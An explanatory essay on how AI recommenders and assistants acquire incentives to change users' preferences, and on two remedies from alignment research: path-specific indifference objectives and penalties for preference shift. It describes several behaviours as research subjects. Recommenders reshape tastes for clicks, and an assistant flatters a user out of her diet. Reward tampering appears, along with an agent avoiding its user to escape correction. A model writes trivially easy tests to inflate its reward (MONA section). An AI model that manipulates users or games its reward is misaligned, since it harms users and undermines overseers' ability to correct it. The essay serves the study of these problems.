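# Indifference or penalties: two ways to stop an AI system from changing what people want

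## How an AI system comes to have a reason to change what people want

Developers train many AI systems to satisfy people. A video platform rewards its recommender, the software that picks what each viewer sees next, whenever the viewer clicks. A chatbot company rewards its model when a human rater prefers its answer. Such training usually treats people's preferences as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer. But preferences change, partly because of the system's own output. The system can therefore raise its score either by serving the preferences people already have or by changing them into ones that are easier to serve. Researchers have proposed two remedies for the system changing preferences, indifference and penalization, and both rest on this account of how the problem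 arises.

### A recommender that earns by the click

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a small recommender simulation from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender picks an article for each user who turns up, and the user clicks with a probability that reflects how much that type of user likes that type of article. Each click earns the recommender one point. Users who click then turn up more often, and users grow fonder of whatever topic they have just seen.

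Suppose a user likes gardening and politics equally, clicks on about half the articles on either topic, and loses interest in one as their taste for the other grows. A recommender that alternates between the topics keeps getting a click on about every second article. If it shows politics every day instead, it does equally well at first and then better, because each article makes the user more likely to click on the next. Eventually the user clicks on nearly everything it recommends. In the same way, ordinary training led the simulated recommender to gradually draw predictable users to the platform and make their tastes even more predictable.

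From the start, some preferences also make a user easier to keep engaged. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) notes that a platform may have more content for some preferences, and that a strong liking for one kind of content can lead to more engagement than a neutral attitude. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give a recommender a reason to show posts that stir up strong feelings. If a recommender completely overwrote someone's preferences and that person stayed engaged, the usual engagement metrics would count the result as a success.

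Training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour brings in more clicks over the period that the developer scores, so a recommender can learn to change users' tastes even if nobody designed it to manipulate them and it has no concept of a taste. Other AI systems can have the same problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it scores better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the diet, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

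### The recommender as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance variables and utilities whose arrows show what affects what. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) instead used a causal version to work out, from a system's objective and surroundings, what the system would benefit from learning or influencing.

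The recommender needs four nodes. A square stands for its action, the choice of article. One circle stands for the user's preferences and another for the other relevant state of the world, the user's loyalty to the platform. A diamond stands for the reward, the clicks. An arrow runs from the action to preferences, because people come to like what they see, and another from the action to loyalty, because a good recommendation brings people back. Preferences, loyalty and the action each have an arrow to the reward, the last because users can only click on articles they are shown. Dotted arrows into the square mark what the system can observe before it chooses. The arrows may not form a loop, so a recommender that acts every day gets a new set of nodes for each day, with an arrow from each day's preferences to the next day's.

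The drawing shows only which things can affect which. To calculate anything, an analyst must also specify the functions that link the nodes and assign probabilities to everything outside the drawing. The analyst can then look for an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected total of the utility nodes.

### The incentive and the test for it

The 2019 paper defined an "intervention incentive", which exists on a variable if the system would score better were that variable set differently. That net is too wide. A recommender would score better if its users had arrived with more convenient tastes, yet no article it shows can alter the tastes they arrived with. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues therefore narrowed the idea to variables that the system's own decision can reach. Their *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable $X$ if, for every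 optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ makes these two quantities differ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $U$ is total utility, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes when it decides. The right-hand side is the utility the system can expect from its actual policy. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if $X$ alone took the value it would have had if the system had done $d$, while everything else followed from what the system really does. For the recommender, this means the user sees the same articles but has the tastes that a month of other articles would have produced. If expected clicks would then be different, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) states the condition less formally,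 saying that the system must have both the ability to influence the variable and a motive to do so.

Checking the definition directly requires knowing all the functions and probabilities, but the graphical test requires only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the action through $X$ to a utility node. For a system that acts repeatedly, analysts fix a policy for the later choices and examine one choice at a time. The "only if" half holds because the two sides of the formula are equal when either part of the path is missing. If no path leads from the action to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whichever $d$ the system picks. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then changing $X$ doesn't change utility.

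A diagram "admits" an incentive if some choice of functions and probabilities consistent with its arrows would produce that incentive. The system itself may not have the incentive, because an arrow marks only a possible dependence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore hold, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, that a diagram can show that such an instrumental goal is absent, but not that it is present. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its reliability depends on how well the analyst knows what causes what.

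The recommender's diagram has a path from the action to preferences and on to clicks, so the system could have an incentive to change preferences. In the simulation it does have one, because exposure raises fondness, which raises clicks. The test also flags a second path, which runs through loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues don't object to this one, because a platform may fairly build loyalty by giving good service. The test finds what the system could influence to raise its score, but people have to decide which of those things should be off limits.

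### Incentives, side effects and benefits

People's tastes would also have changed without the system, so a preference shift is measured against a baseline. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use a baseline of inaction, in which the system does nothing at every step. Whatever the baseline, we cannot tell from a shift alone whether the system gained by it.

A side effect is a shift that the system causes without gaining anything from it. A recommender that picks articles at random has no objective that a change in preferences could serve, but it still caused some drift in the simulation because users come to like what they see more. The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes such cases. Even if every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction, there is no incentive to control that variable if no path leads from it to utility. A system may also fail to cause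 a shift it would gain from, for instance because it has not discovered how.

This literature uses the word "incentive" inconsistently. The 2024 paper uses the term "incentives for reward influence" for any case where all optimal policies make a person's preferences evolve differently than inaction would, which includes side effects. In its example, the objective rewards only random behaviour. If that behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, there is an incentive under the broad definition but no instrumental control incentive. The narrower sense is better for comparing remedies, because changing the objective can remove the system's gain from a shift without removing the shift itself.

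A change in what someone wants can leave them better off even when the system's objective rewards it, and can harm them even when it is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. It nudges her anyway, she works out, and once energised she wants it to keep nudging her, even at times when she is tired. Teaching software and therapy chatbots exist largely to influence people, and a developer may well reward them for doing so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and focuses its concern on large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave the person worse off.

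### Which version of the person to satisfy

Rewarding the system for truly satisfying the person would not settle this, because the person can rate the same act differently before and after their preferences change.

The standard model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The 2024 paper extends it to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, written $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$, which has a separate reward function for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Each $\theta$ is a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they would rate a step. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next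 cognitive state together with the next state of the world, so an action can change how the person rates later steps as well as the world itself.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. After one exposure he enters an influenced state, where he rates a conspiracy theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. There are three ways to add up his scores over three steps. The *real-time* objective scores each step by the reward function Bob holds at that step, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$. The *initial* objective scores every step by the reward function he starts with, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, and the *final* objective by the one he ends with, $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$, where $H$ is the number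 of steps.

| Three steps of | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Doing nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Two of the three objectives favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and all three are plausible readings of "satisfy Bob". They also resemble what developers do. A recommender that learns from clicks as they arrive optimises something like the real-time sum. Carroll and colleagues interpret the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings as similar to the final one, because raters judge a reply after it may have influenced them, and flattery can raise the rating.

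The number of steps also matters. Over two steps, conspiracy theories score 0 under the real-time objective and doing nothing scores 20, so influence scores higher only once there is a third step. The paper proves a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that is optimal in real time will influence the person. However, shortening the horizon does not reliably prevent influence. Clickbait raises reward immediately but lowers it later, when disillusioned users rate the platform's recommendations lower, so a recommender with a short horizon has more reason to use it.

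Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to hold. Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense, and treating his cognitive state as another part of the world does not resolve the ambiguity. Someone must still choose which $\theta$ scores each step, and the obvious choice, the current one, brings back the real-time objective. Many readers will want the system to leave Bob alone and may be glad that it nudged Diana, but her case has the same numbers as his, so the mathematics cannot distinguish them. The question also arises outside toy models. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people's unstable moral preferences, asks which preference an AI system should follow when the preferences change significantly over time.

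Both remedies change the system's objective. Indifference rewrites it so that shifting a person's preferences neither raises nor lowers the score. Farquhar and colleagues do this with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the person's preferences. Penalization lowers the score when it measures a shift in preferences. Carroll and colleagues do this in their 2022 paper by penalizing departures from "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust enough to leave unpenalized.

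## The case for indifference: removing the reason to change preferences

Farquhar and colleagues would rather a recommender had no incentive to influence people's preferences, even for the better. They doubt that anyone can specify which preferences are good, for example how much someone should enjoy politics or how firmly they should hold a belief. A designer would have to do this before rewarding the system for leaving people with good preferences.

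Removing the incentive requires much less of the designer. A platform can work out what bandwidth costs and what a returning customer is worth, and reward its recommender accordingly. It has to mark people's preferences as off limits, but it doesn't have to rank them. It also doesn't have to agree with its users about whether changing their preferences is acceptable. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) note in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an amoral company might be happy for its software to alter opinions to get more clicks, while the users would object strongly. Removing the incentive meets the users' objection without anyone having to decide what they should think.

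The approach also doesn't depend on detecting attempts to change preferences. Everitt and colleagues argue that if a system gains nothing from reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes its own reward, the protection holds however capable the system becomes. The same reasoning applies to preferences. A more capable recommender may be better at changing people's tastes and hiding it, but that added skill doesn't give it a reason to change them.

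### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily harm it. Their model splits the state of the world into a delicate part, $z$, and a robust part, $s$. In the recommender simulation, users' tastes are delicate and their loyalty to the platform is robust.

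The paper lists five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine, as with political views. A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. A reward may be clear but unenforceable. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, a system that altered it might also switch off the punishment for doing so. The law may forbid a reward, since a trading system that deliberately moves an asset's price may be manipulating the market. Finally, designers may leave something out because of how they have divided up the work, much as a judge may be asked to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

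The argument rests mainly on the first two reasons, which fit preferences best. Someone who thinks designers can rank preferences well enough, at least in clear cases such as addiction, will see less need for indifference. The other three reasons explain why the method also suits problems unrelated to taste or belief.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough to remove the reason to change it, because the state can still affect what the reward measures, as tastes affect clicks. The designer has to address the whole path from action to preferences to reward.

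Manipulability matters because removing an incentive prevents only deliberate harm. Farquhar and colleagues call an influence intentional when a system has an incentive to influence a variable and does so, a definition that applies to any software. Their method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it.

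### Building the objective

The method uses *path-specific effects*, a concept from the study of cause and effect that Judea Pearl defined in 2001. They measure how much of one thing's influence on another travels along chosen routes. Medical researchers have used them to separate the different ways a treatment works.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so may affect students' test results directly, because they can watch it again, and indirectly, because fewer of them turn up. The indirect effect is how much results would change if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it had gone online. The direct effect is how much they would change if the lecture went online but attendance stayed where it would otherwise have been. A path-specific objective for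 a recommender isolates the direct effect in the same way, by keeping preferences where they would otherwise have been.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action, written $\bar a$, such as recommending an article at random. Also assume a policy $\pi$ for the system's later choices, namely the one it currently expects to follow.
2. Work out how the person's preferences would evolve after the default action. Call the result $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
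3. Insert those values everywhere that preferences enter the model, in place of the preferences that the candidate action would really produce.
4. Score the candidate action $a$ in this edited model.

In simplified notation, the result that Farquhar and colleagues derive is

$$\mathrm{score}(a) \;=\; \mathcal{U}\big(a;\ \text{later policy } \pi;\ \text{preferences } \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a};\ \text{chance } \epsilon\big)$$

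The left side is the path-specific objective for the candidate action $a$. The right side is the total utility if the system does $a$ now and follows $\pi$ later, while preferences develop as they would have after $\bar a$. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for all chance events the model doesn't explain. The two sides are equal up to a constant. Strictly, a path-specific effect is the score of $a$ minus the score of $\bar a$, but the score of $\bar a$ is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

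The user in the earlier example likes gardening and politics equally. If the default is to alternate between the two, which keeps the user's tastes even, the system must score every plan as if those tastes will stay even. A run of politics articles then scores about one click for every two articles, the same as a mixture, because the extra clicks the run would actually bring in no longer count. The system therefore has no reason either to narrow the user's interests or to keep them broad.

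### Why the incentive disappears

The edit removes the arrows that run to the person's next preferences from the system's actions and from the rest of the world, starting at the moment of decision. Cutting only the arrows from the system's actions would leave an indirect path, because a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, a loyal user sees more articles, and the articles change the user's tastes. After both cuts, no path leads from the action to preferences, so the edited diagram cannot contain an instrumental control incentive on preferences, according to the graphical test for such incentives.

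The arrows still exist in the world where the recommender operates, but the system's incentives depend on how it is scored. Training on this objective favours whatever does best in the edited model, so the edited diagram shows those incentives. The trained system can still change preferences as a side effect of pursuing something else.

This removes the incentive only if the inserted preferences do not depend on the system's actions, even indirectly. If designers insert the preferences that the system's behaviour would actually produce, they restore the ordinary objective and the incentive to change preferences.

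Indifference also differs from an instruction to keep preferences as they are. A system scored on keeping tastes constant could raise its score by discouraging a user who, for their own reasons, wanted to take up a new interest. Under a path-specific objective, the system gains nothing by causing or preventing that change.

### Three ways to fill in the preferences

The formula works with any default action, but designers still have to choose one and estimate what it would have led to. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods.

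| Method | What designers insert | What they inserted in the recommender simulation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Preferences as they would develop under a trusted default policy, $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | Tastes after random recommendations | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Preferences as a simple rule predicts them, $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | Tastes in which each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step | Knowledge of how preferences usually change |
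| Fixed state | Recorded preferences, $\bar z = z_t$ | The tastes users started with | A record of preferences, and little natural change |

In these formulas, $t$ is the time of the decision and $n$ is the number of steps ahead. The policy baseline is the most principled of the three because it models how people would have changed if a more trustworthy policy had made the recommendations. The other two are shortcuts for designers who cannot run that simulation. A fixed state is the easiest to use and may be accurate enough over a few days. Over several years, people's tastes would change, and the system would be relying on outdated preferences unless designers updated the record.

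Any of the three removes the incentive to change people's preferences, as long as the values don't depend on the action being scored. The three differ in how well the system then serves people and in the course they assume a person would otherwise have taken.

### The ice-cream example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small invented world in which a system tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the system takes the long path, the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the system arrives. The short path is faster, but a person is standing on it. The system can clear the short path by shoving the person into a river.

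| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person goes into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary reward-maximising system pushes the person aside and then takes the short route, for a total reward of 10. The reward function does not include the person's welfare, and the person's position matters only because it blocks the route.

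The designer can now treat the person's position as delicate and use the fixed-state method. At the first decision the person is on the path, so the designer scores every plan as if the person will stay there. Taking the short way scores 0. Barging and then taking the short way also scores 0, because in the edited model the person is still on the path after the barge. The long way scores 1, so the system takes it and ends up with the melted ice cream.

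Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty would work just as well in a world this simple. Any penalty above 9 for barging would make the long way the better choice. They measure each system against an "oracle", a corrected reward that uses a penalty of 11 to include what the designers really want.

| System | What it does | Expected actual reward | Expected path-specific score | Expected reward with the charge of 11 |
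|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, sometimes acting at random | Adapts | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific system gets the best available result on the corrected reward, even though it was never given that reward. The designers in this example could have specified the penalty, but nobody knows how large a penalty to set for making someone a keener follower of politics. The example shows that a system can avoid using someone as a means even when its designers haven't set a penalty for doing so, though it doesn't prove that a penalty for preference change must fail.

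The system in the last row of the table has a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. At its next decision, the recorded position is "in the river". The short way now scores 10 and the long way 1, so the system takes the short way. The accidents lower its average on the corrected reward to 0.9. A system that kept to the long way after an accident would do even worse, because the charge of 11 would still apply and it would collect only 1.

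The system would do the same if the person had simply fallen in. It responds to a change in the delicate state, but it never had a reason to cause that change. A recommender built this way would start showing more politics to a user who had become interested during an election, because its next decision would begin from the user's new tastes rather than their old ones.

Farquhar and colleagues say that people often want this flexibility, and the user following an election surely does. It looks less attractive in the riverbank example, because the refreshed record includes changes that the system caused by accident, and the system then benefits from them. If the example had included an action for pulling the person out of the water, the fixed-state objective would not have rewarded it.

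### Earlier versions of the idea

The basic idea is older than the 2022 paper. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, set out a way to choose an action $A$ for its effect on an outcome $C$ while ignoring any effect that passes through a third variable $B$. Taylor credits the original idea to Chris Olah. For a recommender, $C$ would be the clicks and $B$ the user's preferences. The proposal uses two separate draws of the action:

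$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(C)\,], \qquad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

Here $d$ and $d'$ are probability distributions over actions, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the calculation sets a variable directly. The action $A$, drawn from $d$, determines the preferences. The action $A'$, drawn from $d'$, determines everything else, and the system tries to improve only this second choice. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no other $d'$ scores better when $d$ determines the preferences. Such a $d$ always exists, though it may have to mix several actions at random. Taylor's version therefore takes its default from the system's own distribution over actions, whereas a policy baseline would take it from a trusted outsider.

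A commenter on Taylor's post described a game that shows what this kind of score leaves out. The system outputs 0 or 1. An opponent sees the output and copies it, and the system earns a point only if the two numbers differ, so in reality it can never earn anything. But if it ignores its effect on the opponent, choosing at random is optimal and gives an expected score of 0.5. An indifferent system optimizes its score for a hypothetical world, which differs from the real one wherever the ignored influence matters.

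In another example from the comments, a fair coin lands, the system sees it and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin came up heads. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the method draws the button's state without regard to the coin the system has just seen, so if paperclips are worth more, the system makes paperclips every time.

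The path-specific version can avoid this, depending on how designers fill in the values. Policy and state baselines use forecasts of the delicate state based on the current state of the world, so they can account for the coin. This isn't possible with a fixed state, which is based on the assumption that nothing will change. A recommender with a fixed-state objective would respond to a user's new interests only once they had developed, even if there were clear signs beforehand, such as a search for baby names.

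*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, takes a slightly different approach by treating the ignored variable as if it were independent of the action. The designer still has to choose a default, because the method needs an assumed distribution over actions to determine what values that variable would take.

*Agent Incentives* applies the idea to recommenders. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The designers freeze this model, so changing the real user's opinions cannot raise the reward. The system is still rewarded for choosing articles that the model predicts the user will like, so it continues to serve the user.

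The model must predict what the *original* user would click on. If designers train it on people who have already used the recommender for weeks, its predictions will include the recommender's influence, and posts that only influenced users would click on may seem good. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw that post on its own.

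Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen preference model as an example of the fixed-state method, and they interpret several other proposals similarly. In decoupled approval, the designer rewards an action other than the one the system took, which amounts to a policy baseline drawn from the system's own policy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, who built the recommender simulation, moved their recommenders between separate groups of users at every step so that a recommender would usually not benefit from the tastes it had shaped. Their method reuses the groups after a fixed number of steps, so it weakens the incentive to shape tastes but does not remove it.

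### Scoring by fixed preferences is not enough

A designer could freeze a person's preferences when scoring outcomes but still predict those outcomes using the preferences the person will really have. This gives the system a new reason to interfere.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* for the case where the system's own reward function can change. In their example, the system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. If the system passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The system can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

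An ordinary system sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. One remedy is to have the system judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. At time $k$, it then maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at time $t$. This removes the benefit of switching the tiles, but the system's behaviour now depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

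Suppose the system predicts its own later actions realistically. It foresees that if the user corrects its reward function, it will later go after diamonds, which its present reward function counts as a loss, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Suppose instead that it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. A correction then makes no difference to the plan, so the system has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In the example, it happens to pass the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic planner "TI-considering" and the other "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of a system with a changing objective to undo its own earlier work.

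Scoring the future by a person's present preferences can give an AI system a reason to keep those preferences fixed. Suppose an assistant scores every future meal by Alice's present wish to eat well, and correctly predicts that she will order pizza if she changes her mind. It has no reason to make her easier to please, but it does have a reason to stop her from changing her mind. An indifferent assistant also simulates how she would behave if she kept her present preferences. In that simulation she continues to eat well whatever happens to her real wishes, so the assistant gains nothing by preserving them. The drawback is that it plans for behaviour that may differ from what Alice actually does.

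Scoring by fixed preferences removes the diagram's arrow from preferences to reward, but it leaves any path that runs from preferences through the rest of the world to reward. The diagram in *Agent Incentives* has no such path, because opinions affect the reward only through clicks, so the frozen model is enough there. The recommender simulation has one, through loyalty. A recommender that counted only predicted clicks, but forecast loyalty from real clicks, could still gain by changing tastes. Farquhar and colleagues prevent this by inserting the default preferences wherever preferences enter the model.

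Everitt and colleagues rule out the gap by assumption. Their result for the TI-ignoring planner requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning it cannot directly affect the rest of the world, and *state-based*, meaning a reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function has since become. Privacy may nearly hold for code inside a machine, but it does not hold for human preferences, because people act on what they want. Methods designed to protect a reward function therefore need the extra simulation step before they can protect a person.

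The paper also proposes *counterfactual reward functions*. The designer chooses a safe policy that exerts very little influence, and the system predicts what its reward function would have become under that policy. It then pursues this predicted reward function in the real world. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The system predicts that the user would then have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline.

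Unlike a frozen record, a counterfactual reward function accounts for changes that haven't happened yet, so the system can plan for them. But the system may still gain from finding out what its reward function would have been, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could do this by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

### What designers need to know

A path-specific objective requires a causal graph, so designers have to decide what the variables are, which ones affect which, and which ones count as a person's preferences. If they leave out the user's mood, and the system can affect mood and mood affects clicks, then the objective still rewards the system for getting clicks by changing the user's mood. Designers also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and tastes. Indifference relieves them of ranking people's preferences, but deciding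 what to treat as delicate, and therefore what the system must not use, is still a moral choice.

Estimating the effects is harder. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond a single time step, no matter how many trials are run.

For example, a user's loyalty after one recommendation affects both how many clicks come next and how the user's tastes develop, since loyal users see more articles. To score a candidate action, the designer has to count clicks using the loyalty that the candidate would produce, but work out tastes using the loyalty that the default would produce. No user can receive both recommendations at the same moment, so no experiment, however large, can observe both levels of loyalty together. A 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl shows that this problem arises whenever the action affects a variable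 that influences the outcome both along a path the designer wants to count and along one the designer has cut.

This difficulty doesn't arise in a simulation, because the designer knows every function and can replay the same chance events under both actions. In the recommender simulation, the method added less than 15% to training time. Outside a simulation, designers have to make assumptions about how what happens under one action relates to what would have happened under the other, and they may be able to put bounds on the size of the effect without measuring it exactly.

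This is a serious obstacle to computing the objective correctly, but less of one to removing the incentive. Even a poor estimate of how someone's tastes would have developed removes the system's incentive to change those tastes, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action and the designers have drawn the graph correctly. But a poor estimate makes the service worse, because the system chooses articles to suit tastes that don't quite match the person's.

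### Later relatives of the method

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception, removing the paths that give a system a reason to deceive. The study tested this method in two simple games, along with *shielding*, which monitors a system for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one. Shielding needs a way to recognise deception when it occurs, while the path-specific method needs a graph that shows how deception would benefit the system.

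A larger departure came from the lead author of the 2022 paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make a system indifferent to the rewards from all its later actions, instead of to one delicate part of the world. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later on. MONA strengthens it only for its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval score $r^A$:

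$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\,\big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The system can therefore learn to make long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer in advance.

The paper applies the same incentive test as the path-specific work and proves that a MONA system choosing an action at step $i$ has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinarily trained system has an incentive to control all of them. MONA avoids the identification problem because nothing that happens after the current step enters the score, so nobody has to estimate how a person's preferences would have developed. But it also gives up everything useful that the system might have learned from the real consequences of its actions.

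Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA with language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked how well the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Writing easy tests resembles shaping a user's tastes, because in both cases an early action changes the standard for judging later actions.

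The experiments also showed that the problem can return if the overseer's approval depends on the outcome. Similarly, path-specific objectives require that the inserted values not depend on the action. In both methods, the incentive returns through any part of the score that the system's actions can influence.

MONA does not prevent every kind of preference change. It cannot stop a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply, because the reward arrives at once. The system also still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. However, MONA could remove the reason for a slower strategy, in which a chatbot changes what the user wants early in a conversation so that its later answers will please them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because a system trained this way will not discover good strategies that its overseer cannot understand.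 In January 2025 they presented it as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a system that estimates a person's well-being and tries to improve it, so its objective depends on how the person changes. *Meta-preferences* limit which policies the system may use. They govern how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values, and whether it may shape what the person comes to care about. The framework doesn't require designers to rank the preferences themselves, which Farquhar and colleagues thought hopeless, but someone must still specify how much change is too much and measure how much has occurred.

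## The case for penalties: measuring preference change and charging for it

Carroll and colleagues took on both of those tasks in their 2022 paper. They argue that every recommender influences its users' preferences to some degree, even one that shows random articles, so a platform that chooses a recommender is unavoidably choosing how its users will change. Scoring recommenders by engagement alone isn't neutral either, because it sets the penalty for changing preferences to zero, and Carroll and colleagues hold that there should be a penalty.

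They want designers to do three things before releasing a recommender: predict how it would shift users' preferences, judge whether that shift looks unwanted, and, if it does, train the recommender to avoid it. The first step would be useful on its own. A company could plot how each candidate recommender would change its users' tastes and look more closely at any that would move them in an unusual direction.

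There is some evidence from real platforms that feeds change people. *Constructive Alignment* cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which altering the feed changed the emotions they expressed, and another in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised. These experiments concern mood and political opinion, and the second removed the whole platform, not just its recommender. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a more relevant 2014 study, in which people who used a film recommender received a narrower range of films over time. Those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience, so the narrowing was not obviously bad for them. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

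### Short-sighted recommenders also shift preferences

Some researchers have suggested making recommenders short-sighted, so that they get no reward for later clicks. Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simulation. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long run and another to maximise it only at the current step. The long-run recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of preference space. The short-sighted one pushed tastes towards the same region, but much less strongly.

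The short-sighted recommender gained nothing from its users' later tastes, so it shifted them only as a side effect. Indifference removes a system's incentive to shift preferences, but this recommender had no such incentive. A penalty still applies because it depends on how far preferences have moved, whatever the cause.

A short training period rules out any influence that takes longer than the period, as Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper. But it also favours clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer periods.

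### Learning how tastes change

The 2022 method describes a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and an item of content as another list, $x_t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item:

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$$

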